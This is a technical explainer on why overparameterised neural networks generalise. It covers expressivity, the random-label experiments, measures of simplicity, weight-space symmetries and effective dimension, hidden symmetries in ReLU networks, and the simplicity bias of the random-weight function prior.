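# Expressivity, weight-space symmetry and simplicity bias in neural network training

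## Parameters, functions and what a network can express

A neural network is a function determined by many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks usually have many more weights than examples, so a vast number of functions would match the examples equally well, and most of them would give poor answers on new inputs. In practice, training tends to produce a function that works well on new inputs. Attempts to explain this draw on three connected ideas. Expressivity is the range of functions a network architecture can represent with some setting of its weights. A weight-space symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a network or its training to produce simple functions among those that fit the data.

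### A network with two hidden neurons

Write f(θ, x) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. A very small case has one number as input, two hidden neurons, and one number as output:

f(θ, x) = v₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + v₂·max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Each hidden neuron's output is therefore flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other, and the network adds two such functions together. It has six parameters, θ = (w₁, b₁, v₁, w₂, b₂, v₂).

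Suppose the training data consist of two examples, where the input 1 should give 2 and the input 3 should give 1. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from these targets. Here it is the mean squared error L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the n examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but computes each step from a small random sample of the training set, called a mini-batch. Weight decay adds a penalty γ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so each step also shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion.

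Many settings of the six weights bring the loss to zero. One setting uses a single neuron, f(x) = max(0, 2.5 − 0.5x), with all three of the other neuron's weights set to zero. Another uses both neurons, f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 5·max(0, x − 2). The two functions agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. At x = 2 the first gives 1.5 and the second gives 4; at x = 4 they give 0.5 and −2. Their training loss is the same, but weight decay penalizes the second more because its squared weights sum to 35, compared with 7.5 for the first.

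Gradient descent changes a network's weights, but the network's predictions depend only on the function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that assigns to each setting θ of the weights the function f_θ that the network computes. The map is many-to-one. For example, doubling w₁ and b₁ while halving v₁ leaves the function unchanged.

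A network generalises when it also does well on new data from the same source as its training data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the standard definitions for a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. The empirical error is the fraction of training examples the classifier gets wrong, the true risk is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, and the generalisation gap is the difference between them. Researchers estimate the true risk from the error on a held-out test set. If a network fits its training data perfectly, the gap equals the true risk.

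### What an architecture can represent and what training reaches

The two-neuron network can express only continuous, piecewise linear functions with at most two kinks. Adding neurons quickly widens this range. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can take any values on n distinct points in d dimensions. The proof projects the points onto a line along which no two coincide, sorts them, and gives each point its own neuron, with a threshold just before that point and after the previous one. Only the first neuron is active at the first point, so its output weight can be set to produce the first value. The first two neurons are active at the second point, so the second output weight can then be set to correct the remaining error, and so on. This construction gives the two-neuron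 solution above, with thresholds at 0 and 2.

Training may fail to find weights that represent a function, even when such weights exist. The usual example is parity, which outputs 1 if the number of ones among n bits is odd. Parity depends only on the count of ones, which takes n + 1 values, so the same recipe represents it exactly with n + 1 hidden neurons. Yet *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes parity as the canonical hard case for gradient-based learning. Michael Kearns showed in 1998 that algorithms that learn from statistical averages over the data, as gradient methods largely do, need exponentially many queries to learn a parity in the worst case. Variants of SGD can learn easier versions, in which only a few of the bits count.

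Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same gap in a less contrived setting. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸ functions from seven bits to one, and they checked that the network could express almost all of them. But plain SGD often failed to reach zero training error, even after many thousands of steps. They switched to a variant that fills each mini-batch preferentially with the examples on which the network has recently done worst, and it succeeded in almost all cases. Researchers therefore distinguish an architecture's nominal capacity, which is everything it can represent, from its effective capacity, which is what a given training procedure can reach.

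### The random-label experiment

Before 2016, it was reasonable to hope that large networks had small effective capacity, and that this kept them from simply memorising their training data. Classical learning theory makes this idea precise by bounding the generalisation gap for every function in a class at once, provided the class is not too rich. It measures richness by how well the class can fit arbitrary labels. The VC dimension, for instance, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

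Zhang and colleagues tested this hope directly. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one, then trained standard image classifiers without changing any other setting. The random labels had no relation to the images, so a network could lower its training error only by memorising them. The table gives their results with data augmentation and weight decay switched off.

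| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

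Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the real ones. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, again with no retuning. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fitted the whole training set, and its test error rose steadily with the fraction of labels corrupted.

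Explicit penalties did not account for the difference either. On the real CIFAR-10 labels, weight decay raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. On ImageNet, removing data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (the random silencing of neurons during training) lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points. This was a large drop, but the resulting 59.80% was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. AlexNet was an exception in that it failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

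Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this undermines the appeal to a small effective capacity. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, training error would stay close to true risk. With random labels the true risk is at chance level, so training error should also have been high, but it was close to zero. This does not contradict the classical bounds, because these networks fail to meet the condition under which the bounds guarantee generalisation, and a rich class may still generalise well on particular kinds of data. But the same architecture with the same optimiser generalised from the true labels and memorised the random ones, so expressivity, which was identical in both cases, cannot explain the difference. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, still cite the experiment as the striking demonstration of a disconnect between expressivity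 and generalisation.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, return to functions of seven bits and train networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit those 64 examples perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other 64. A network that generalises must therefore be strongly biased towards some of the functions that fit. Mingard and colleagues divide the possible sources of this bias into the architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data.

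### Measures of simplicity

The usual proposal is that the preference is for simple functions. "Simple" has several meanings in this literature, and they are not interchangeable.

Description length counts the bits needed to specify a function. Its ideal form, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the function's full table of outputs, and no algorithm can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues, like Mingard and colleagues, use a stand-in based on Lempel-Ziv compression. They list the function's outputs in order as a string of n zeros and ones, count the distinct "words" N that the compression algorithm needs when it reads the string forwards and backwards, and compute

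K_LZ = log₂(n) · [N(forwards) + N(backwards)] / 2

with the value log₂(n) for a constant string.

Total variation measures how much the output moves up and down. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) computes it by adding up the absolute changes in the output along the straight line between two training inputs, then averaging over many such pairs. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the output of the one-neuron solution above falls from 2 to 1, a variation of 1. The output of the two-neuron solution rises from 2 to 4 and then falls to 1, a variation of 5.

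Other measures describe the network's internals, such as the number of active neurons (those that contribute to the output) or the rank of a layer's weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the layer passes on. Effective dimension is the number of independent parameter changes that alter the function near a given setting of the weights. The two-neuron network has six parameters but an effective dimension of at most four, because increasing a neuron's incoming weights and shrinking its outgoing weight to compensate leaves the function unchanged.

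Description length and total variation depend only on the function a network computes, whereas neuron count, rank and effective dimension depend on its particular weights, and different weights can compute the same function. For example, two neurons with identical input weights and biases, each with half the output weight, compute the same function as one neuron with the full output weight. A single neuron with a very large output weight is simple by neuron count but complex by total variation.

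The measures can disagree widely about a function such as parity. Parity has a short description, since its rule fits in one line, but *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) points out that it has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any bit always flips the answer. The Lempel-Ziv estimate doesn't reflect the short rule either. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) reports a score of 45 for parity in a small Boolean system and treats the function as complex on that basis. An output string such as 101010… has high entropy, because it is half ones and half zeros, but a low Lempel-Ziv score. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the measures they tried correlate across the functions a random network produces, but they left open which best captures the regularity of real data.

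Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that the classical theorems concern the richness of a class of functions, and no comparable theorem ties the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation. Description length depends on the encoding language, so changing the language can make a long description short. Parameter count is also unreliable as a measure of simplicity, since the family sin(αx) has a single parameter but an infinite VC dimension. The measures can still be useful, but these problems mean that any claimed link between simplicity and generalisation is partly a claim about the data.

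*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for one family of networks that output strings, the smallest weight norm that can produce a string grows in proportion to K/log₂K, where K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Weight decay would then roughly penalize description length. The theorem holds in the limit of large K and concerns the smallest possible norm, which training may not reach. In practice, a smaller norm also doesn't always mean a lower test error. For linear models on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that a preprocessing step raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390 while halving the test error.

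### Symmetries of the weights and symmetries of the data

"Symmetry" also has two meanings here. A weight-space symmetry changes θ but keeps f(θ, x) the same for every x. Swapping the two hidden neurons is an example, whatever the data are. A symmetry of the data changes x but keeps the correct answer the same, as when a photograph of a cat is slightly rotated or cropped. A network's output is not guaranteed to stay the same under such a change. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, v₁ = v₂ = 1 and both thresholds at zero, the small network computes |x|, which is the same for x and −x, but with most other parameter settings its output depends on the sign of x.

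Data augmentation teaches a network the symmetries of the data by adding transformed copies of the training examples. In the ImageNet experiments of Zhang and colleagues, it improved test accuracy more than any other single regulariser, raising it from 59.80% to 72.95% with the others off. Weight-space symmetries, by contrast, supply no information about the task. If they affect generalisation, they do so through the effective number of parameters.

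### The balance claim

Jesse Hoogland's essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* describes generalization as "a balance between expressivity (more effective parameters) and simplicity (fewer effective parameters)." The essay introduces singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which different weights can give the same function. It describes the loss surface as a set of valleys. Moving along a valley floor changes the weights but not the loss, so the more dimensions the floor has, the fewer effective parameters the model has. Some of the symmetries behind this exist at every setting of the weights. Hoogland emphasizes those that appear only at special settings, because a network can form or break them during training and so vary its effective dimension to suit the data.

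"Expressivity" in that sentence refers to the parameters in use near one setting of the weights. In the ordinary sense, expressivity is the range of functions an architecture can represent, which does not change during training, and a very expressive architecture may well settle at weights where few of its parameters matter. Whether generalisation requires giving up expressivity therefore depends on which sense is meant. The claim also needs a mechanism that brings training to low-dimensional settings. Singular learning theory provides one for Bayesian inference, but Hoogland names its uncertain relation to SGD as his biggest source of doubt.

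## Weight-space symmetries and effective dimension

Hoogland's claim holds only if the effective dimension of a trained network is far below its number of parameters. In the two-neuron network, rescaling lowered the effective dimension from six to at most four. Larger architectures have many more symmetries, but some symmetries do not lower the effective dimension, and others lower it only at particular settings of the weights.

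### The main symmetries

Given input x, a hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v contributes v·σ(w·x + b) to the next layer, where σ is the activation function, such as ReLU or tanh. Most of the symmetries surveyed in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) follow from a simple property of σ or from the way the network combines the neurons' contributions.

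The order of the neurons within a layer doesn't affect the network's output, because the next layer sums their contributions. If two neurons are identical, swapping them leaves the weights unchanged, and weights with this property are called the symmetric state of that permutation.

The tanh function is odd (tanh(−z) = −tanh(z)), so flipping the sign of a tanh neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The flip changes the neuron's parameters unless they are all zero.

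For ReLU, max(0, λz) = λ·max(0, z) whenever λ is positive, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights w and bias b by λ and dividing its outgoing weights v by λ leaves the network's output unchanged. A fixed factor other than 1 leaves the weights themselves unchanged only if they are all zero. In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) list a different symmetric state for rescaling, in which the incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. This state is symmetric because, for each neuron, one particular factor exchanges the two lengths, which changes nothing if they are already equal. Any neuron with nonzero incoming and outgoing weights can reach this balance by rescaling, so requiring balance does not reduce the set of functions the network can represent, whereas setting the weights to zero switches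 the neuron off.

Batch normalisation takes a neuron's input signal, subtracts its mean over the mini-batch and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights w doubles both the centred signal and the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. This scale invariance has no symmetric state, because rescaling leaves only w = 0 unchanged, and there the formula divides by zero.

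In a transformer, attention sets how strongly each position in a sequence draws on every other position. Each attention head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, which turn an input of width d_m into vectors of smaller width d_k. The strength of a connection depends on these matrices only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. For any invertible d_k × d_k matrix g, replacing W_Q by W_Q·g⁻¹ and W_K by W_K·gᵀ leaves the product unchanged, since g⁻¹·g cancels. If g is a reflection that reverses a single direction n, it leaves both matrices unchanged only if W_Q·n = 0 and W_K·n = 0. In such a symmetric state, both matrices have rank at most d_k − 1, and the head works as if its size were d_k − 1.

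| Symmetry | Change to the weights | Symmetric state | Dimensions removed at typical weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | (w₁, b₁, v₁) ↔ (w₂, b₂, v₂) | Two identical neurons | None |
| Sign flip (tanh) | (w, b, v) → (−w, −b, −v) | All the neuron's weights zero | None |
| Rescaling (ReLU) | (w, b, v) → (λw, λb, v/λ), λ > 0 | All the neuron's weights zero, or balanced lengths | 1 per hidden neuron |
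| Scale invariance (batch normalisation) | w → λw, λ > 0 | None | 1 per normalised neuron |
| Invertible matrix (attention) | W_Q → W_Q·g⁻¹, W_K → W_K·gᵀ | Both matrices low in rank, with a shared lost direction | d_k² per head |

### Counting equivalent settings and dimensions

A layer has finitely many permutations and sign flips. Four tanh neurons allow 4! = 24 orderings, each with 2⁴ = 16 choices of sign, so a typical weight setting is one of 384 that compute the same function. These settings are separate points in weight space, and any continuous path between them changes the function along the way, so the symmetries do not reduce the effective dimension.

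Rescaling does remove dimensions, because λ can vary continuously. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, illustrate this with the smallest case, f(x) = uvx. The function depends only on the product uv, so the two weights supply only one dimension. All the settings with uv = 1, for example, compute the same function, and they form an unbounded curve. The set of settings that compute a given function is called its fibre.

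A ReLU network with 2 inputs, 3 hidden neurons, 1 output and no biases has 3 × 2 incoming weights and 3 outgoing ones, 9 in total. Each hidden neuron can be rescaled independently, which removes 3 dimensions and leaves 6. If rescaling turns every outgoing weight into +1 or −1, the function depends only on those signs and on the 6 numbers in the three incoming weight vectors.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that the same subtraction gives the functional dimension of almost every fully connected ReLU architecture. The functional dimension is the effective dimension maximized over all settings of the weights, so it is the largest number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the outputs on any finite set of inputs. It equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons if the input and every hidden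 layer have width at least two.

This is a very small reduction. The network with three hidden layers of 512 that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had 1,735,178 parameters and 1,536 hidden neurons. Its functional dimension is therefore 1,733,642, which is less than 0.1% below the parameter count and about 35 times the number of training images. Attention has a larger continuous symmetry, but the reduction is still modest. A layer with inputs of width 512 and eight heads of size 64 has 1,048,576 weights in its query, key, value and output matrices. The symmetry between the query and key matrices makes 8 × 64² = 32,768 dimensions redundant. Zhao and colleagues describe the same kind of symmetry between the value and output matrices, which makes another 32,768 redundant. Together, the two symmetries reduce the dimension by one sixteenth.

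All the symmetries counted so far are generic, meaning they exist at every setting of the weights. They remove too few dimensions to bring the effective dimension of a large network close to the size of its training set. If effective dimension explains generalisation, it must be lower at the particular settings that training reaches.

### Why identical neurons stay identical

A generic symmetry gives each function several weight settings without shrinking the set of functions that an architecture can represent. For example, requiring the outgoing weights in the layer of four tanh neurons to be positive and in increasing order would leave only 1/384 of the weight space, but every function would still have a setting there.

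When a network enters a symmetric state, two of its neurons become identical. A single neuron could replace both, so the network can represent only a smaller set of functions. Gradient descent then keeps the two neurons identical, which follows almost directly from the definition of a symmetry.

Take two hidden neurons with 2 inputs each and no biases. Collect the weights of each neuron in a vector of three numbers, a = (w₁₁, w₁₂, v₁) and b = (w₂₁, w₂₂, v₂), so that θ = (a, b) has 6 weights. Let S be the swap, S(a, b) = (b, a). Because the function is the same before and after the swap, so is the loss:

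L(Sθ) = L(θ) for every θ.

Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives a relation between the gradients at the two settings:

∇L(Sθ) = S∇L(θ).

Suppose the neurons are identical, so that Sθ = θ. The relation becomes ∇L(θ) = S∇L(θ), so the two neurons have equal gradients. Each gradient step then changes both by the same amount, and they stay identical throughout training. This holds for every step size and, because the symmetry does not depend on the data, for every mini-batch. It also holds with weight decay, which shrinks both neurons by the same proportion.

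Throughout training, the network therefore computes 2v·σ(w·x), so its 6 weights contain only 3 free numbers. A network with the single neuron c = (w, v) and the output 2v·σ(w·x) would follow exactly the same path with half the step size, because its gradient is the sum of the two equal gradients.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, prove the general result for reflection symmetries. These have the form θ → (I − 2P)θ, where I is the identity matrix and P is a projection onto the directions that the symmetry reverses. For the swap,

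P(a, b) = ½(a − b, b − a).

This projection keeps only the difference between the two neurons. A symmetric state is a setting with Pθ = 0, and moving away from it in one of the directions onto which P projects breaks the symmetry. If a network with d weights starts in a symmetric state, gradient descent and SGD keep it there, and a model with

d − rank(P)

parameters reproduces its function at every step. For the swap, rank(P) = 3 and the count is 6 − 3 = 3.

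The general proof follows the same steps as the example. At a symmetric state, the reflection leaves the gradient unchanged, so P∇L = 0 and a gradient step stays in the subspace where Pθ = 0. This subspace has d − rank(P) dimensions. If the columns of a matrix B are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, we can write θ = Bφ, and gradient descent on the smaller model with weights φ and output f(Bφ, x) takes the same steps as on the original.

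For a single tanh neuron v·tanh(wx), the sign flip reverses both weights, so P is the identity and has rank 2. This correctly leaves 2 − 2 = 0 dimensions, because at v = w = 0 the output is zero and both derivatives vanish, so gradient descent cannot move. In their 2025 paper, Ziyin and colleagues restate the theorem informally, instead using a projector onto the weights that a symmetry leaves unchanged and subtracting its rank. For the swap, both projectors have rank 3, so the answer is the same. For the tanh neuron, their projector has rank 0, so the formula would wrongly leave both dimensions in place.

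The result assumes that the neurons are exactly identical, which almost never happens with random initial weights. Moving two identical neurons apart by equal and opposite amounts of size ε changes the function only by order ε². Swapping the neurons turns +ε into −ε without changing the function, so the odd-order terms cancel. So only 3 of the 6 directions count towards the effective dimension to first order, and for ReLU neurons rescaling removes one of those 3. Singular learning theory uses the learning coefficient instead of a count of directions partly because of the second-order terms. These terms also make training slow to leave a nearly symmetric state, because the gradient that separates the neurons is small while they are close together.

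Ziyin, Xu and Chuang also tested the trap by training a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after making a chosen fraction of its hidden neurons identical. The networks stayed trapped with both plain SGD and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and the final training loss depended on how many neurons had started out distinct. The experiment confirms that the trap holds in practice once a network is in it, but does not show whether training drives a randomly initialised network towards such a state.

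### Symmetries at special weights

A non-generic symmetry exists only at special parameter values. The simplest case is a neuron whose outgoing weight v is zero, so its incoming weights and bias can take any values without affecting the function. A tanh neuron with two inputs and a bias normally contributes four effective dimensions, but at v = 0 it contributes only one, because only changes to v affect the function to first order.

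Another case arises when two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias. The function then depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so it stays the same if one neuron's outgoing weights increase and the other's decrease by the same amount. If their outgoing weights are also equal, this non-generic symmetry exists alongside the generic swap. The swap explains why gradient descent keeps the neurons identical, while the exchange of outgoing weights gives a direction along which the function is exactly constant.

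Weights that cancel give a symmetry of another kind. It comes from the identity max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, which means that reversing the direction of a ReLU neuron changes the function by a purely linear term. If the linear terms from several reversed neurons add up to a constant, the output bias can absorb it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The network

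max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₂ − 1) − 6

computes the same function as

max(0, 2 − x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 1) + max(0, x₂ + 1) − 10.

For instance, both give −6 at x₁ = x₂ = 0. The reversal works because the incoming weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) sum to zero and the outgoing weights are equal. It produces a second, separate parameter setting for the same function but no new flat direction, so it does not lower the effective dimension as a zero outgoing weight does.

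Ramakrishnan proves that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of symmetries beyond the immediate ones, such as permuting, rescaling and merging neurons or dropping inactive ones. He also shows that weights whose only symmetries are permutations and rescalings are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any setting of the weights. The exceptions must satisfy exact equations, such as v = 0 or a weighted sum equal to zero, which random weights satisfy with probability zero. The exceptions can still matter in training, because a network with an outgoing weight of 0.001 computes nearly the same function as one with an outgoing weight of zero and is nearly as insensitive to that neuron's incoming weights.

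### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

With more than one hidden layer, special settings can fill a region of positive volume, and random weights can fall in it. Researchers study this under the name identifiability. A setting of a ReLU network is identifiable if every other setting that computes the same function differs from it only by permutations and rescalings. Any further symmetry is called hidden. For tanh networks, the corresponding symmetries are permutations and sign flips, and Zhao and colleagues cite proofs from the early 1990s that there are no others under known conditions.

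The first results for deep ReLU networks showed that some architectures have identifiable parameter settings. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved in 2020 that these settings fill a positive volume if the layers do not grow wider with depth, at least when the settings are compared only with other typical ones. Elisenda Grigsby, Kathryn Lindsey and David Rolnick reached a similar conclusion in 2023 for networks in which every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. Zhao and colleagues recount that the 2023 experiments also suggested that hidden symmetries are less likely in networks with wide inputs and layers, and more likely in deep networks.

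Ramakrishnan's three-neuron network is a counterexample to one lemma in the 2023 paper. Its weights meet the lemma's geometric conditions and so should be identifiable, but the reversed network computes the same function. He concludes that the conditions can guarantee at most that no equivalent setting of the weights lies nearby, and he leaves this weaker claim as a conjecture.

Grillo and Montúfar avoid the problem by requiring every product of successive weight matrices to have the largest possible rank, whichever neurons are active. This condition excludes Ramakrishnan's example, where the product of the two weight matrices is zero. They prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open region of identifiable settings. These settings are identifiable among all settings, including atypical ones, which makes the theorem stronger than the earlier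 results as well as broader.

An open region may still be a small part of the weight space. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, calculate how large it is for networks with two hidden layers whose first hidden layer, of width n₁ ≥ 2, is no wider than the input. Outside a set of zero volume, identifiability depends only on the signs of the weights and biases that enter the second hidden layer, of width n₂. The outputs of the first hidden layer are never negative, and this allows three kinds of hidden symmetry:

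- A neuron in the second hidden layer is dead if its incoming weights and bias are all negative. It never becomes active, so its weights can change freely.
- It is linear if they are all positive. It is then active for every input, and the network can share out its linear contribution in many ways.
- The second hidden layer hides a first-layer neuron if all its neurons have a positive weight from that neuron, negative weights from all the others, and negative biases.

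Hiding is the least obvious of these, but a chain of two neurons shows how it works. The function max(0, 2·max(0, x) − 1) is zero up to x = ½ and rises after that. The inner neuron's threshold at x = 0 has no visible effect on the output because the outer neuron is still inactive there. Adding t to the inner bias and subtracting 2t from the outer one moves the inner threshold to x = −t and gives max(0, 2·max(0, x + t) − 1 − 2t), which is the same function for every t ≥ −½.

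Since only signs matter, the share of identifiable settings follows from counting sign patterns. Gegenfurtner and colleagues bound it, within any ball of weights centred on zero, by

1 − n₂·2^(−n₁) − n₁·2^(−n₁n₂) ≤ share ≤ (1 − 2^(−(n₁+1)))^n₂.

The share lies between 37.5% and 77% with two neurons in each hidden layer, and is above 99% with ten in each. However, width helps only if the first hidden layer is wide. With ten neurons in the first hidden layer and 1,000 in the second, the upper bound falls to 61%, because the second layer is then likely to contain at least one dead neuron.

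Grillo and Montúfar show that hidden symmetries in deep ReLU networks do not always come from neurons the network could do without, such as dead neurons. They construct an open region of parameter settings where no smaller network of the same depth, with no layer wider than before, computes the same function, yet the weights can still vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing that function. The effective dimension at these settings is lower than the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons.

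## Why random weights mostly produce simple functions

Many weight settings compute the same function, but some functions may take up a much larger share of weight space than others. One can test this directly by drawing weights at random, without training, and recording which functions appear. P(f) denotes the probability that a random draw gives the function f. In Bayesian terms, this distribution is a prior because it describes the network before it is trained on any data.

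### Sampling the functions of a small network

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran this experiment on a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each. They drew all the weights and biases at random, ran the network on each of the 128 possible inputs, and recorded each output as 0 or 1. The 128 outputs, listed in order, identify the function. They repeated this up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function came up.

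If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and 10 billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and the frequencies covered the whole range that the sample could reveal. Ranked from most to least frequent, they closely followed a version of Zipf's law,

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r),

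where r is the function's rank. The formula has no adjustable parameters, since the constant only makes the probabilities add up to one. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If it holds all the way down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that span is extrapolation, because 10 billion draws can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights, or changing their variance, hardly moved the curve.

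Valle Pérez and colleagues then took 100 million draws and plotted each function's frequency against its Lempel-Ziv complexity. They left out functions that appeared only once, since the true probability of such a function may be far below one in 100 million. All the frequent functions had low complexity. They found a similar pattern when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function, or by how often a small change in the input changes the output.

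Increasing the depth from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, probably because the network could express more of them. Adding more layers, up to eight, shifted the distribution back towards simple functions.

A single neuron shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose it has seven binary inputs and no bias term, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + … + w₇x₇ is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 on every input exactly when none of its weights is positive. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens with probability (½)⁷ = 1/128, which is 2¹²¹ times the probability of picking this function uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven binary inputs. A less regular function requires the weights to satisfy more delicate inequalities than these seven sign conditions. Mingard and colleagues recount a more general theorem from 2019, which implies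 that the number of inputs on which this neuron outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. A function chosen uniformly would nearly always output 1 on about half the inputs.

Counting repeats doesn't work for large networks, because the same function almost never comes up twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a Gaussian approximation. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, its outputs under random weights follow a joint Gaussian distribution that one can calculate from the architecture. They used this to estimate the probabilities of 250 labellings that a four-layer convolutional network with random weights gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings had a lower critical sample ratio, the share of inputs with a differently labelled input nearby.

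### The complexity bound

Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis derived a bound in 2018 that applies to many kinds of input-output map, including the folding of RNA sequences. For the parameter-function map it reads

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)−b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the map and on the estimate but not on f.

The idea behind the bound is that a probable function must have a short description. Suppose each weight can take only finitely many values. A computer could then go through every weight setting and tabulate P(f) for every function. From this table, a standard method in coding theory constructs a code in which f has a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so frequent functions have short codewords. A program that contains a description of the architecture can rebuild the table and the code, and then recover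 f from its codeword. The shortest program for f can be no longer than this one, so

K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + K(map) + constant,

where K(map) is the length of the description of the architecture and its allowed weights. A function that comes up once in a thousand draws, for instance, needs only about ten bits on top of that description. Rearranging gives

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(map) + constant).

Replacing the exact K(f) with a practical estimate introduces the constants a and b.

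Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions for this kind of bias. First, the map from weights to functions must have a much shorter description than a typical function. Networks meet this condition because the procedure is short (read the weights, fill in the architecture, evaluate every input). Its description grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits n, whereas a typical function takes about 2ⁿ bits to specify. Second, there must be many possible functions, and third, many more weight settings than functions, so that some functions can be more probable than others. Fourth, the map must be nonlinear. Fifth, it must not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which have a short program but appear complex by any practical estimate. They regard this last condition as the least understood. As evidence that networks meet it, they report that no function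 in their samples had both high probability and high complexity.

The bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but it does not prove that a bias towards simple functions exists. A network that gave every function the same probability, 2⁻¹²⁸, would also satisfy it. The sampling experiment shows that simple functions are much more probable.

An upper bound also allows some simple functions to be rare. Leonid Levin proved a matching lower bound in 1974, but for a universal computer that runs random programs. A function whose shortest program has K bits comes up with probability at least 2^(−K) on such a computer, because coin flips produce that program with probability 2^(−K). A network's weights are not programs in a universal language, and a function with a short program may need finely tuned weights. Mingard and colleagues give the example of a function of five binary inputs that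 outputs 1 exactly when the last two are equal. Its output string is 1001 repeated eight times, which has a very short description, yet the function never appeared in 100 million draws.

Such exceptions make up few of the draws. If K(f) is the exact Kolmogorov complexity, defined so that no program is the beginning of another, then the sum of 2^(−K(f)) over all functions is at most one. Functions whose probability is at least 1,000 times smaller than 2^(−K(f)) therefore make up at most one draw in 1,000. A typical draw has a probability fairly close to the bound, but a function that someone wants the network to learn may be far below it.

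### How steep the bias has to be

Each complex function is rare under random weights, but there are far more complex functions than simple ones. A string of K bits can take 2^K values, so the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. With an ideal measure of complexity, about half of the 2¹²⁸ functions have the maximum complexity, a quarter are one bit simpler, and so on.

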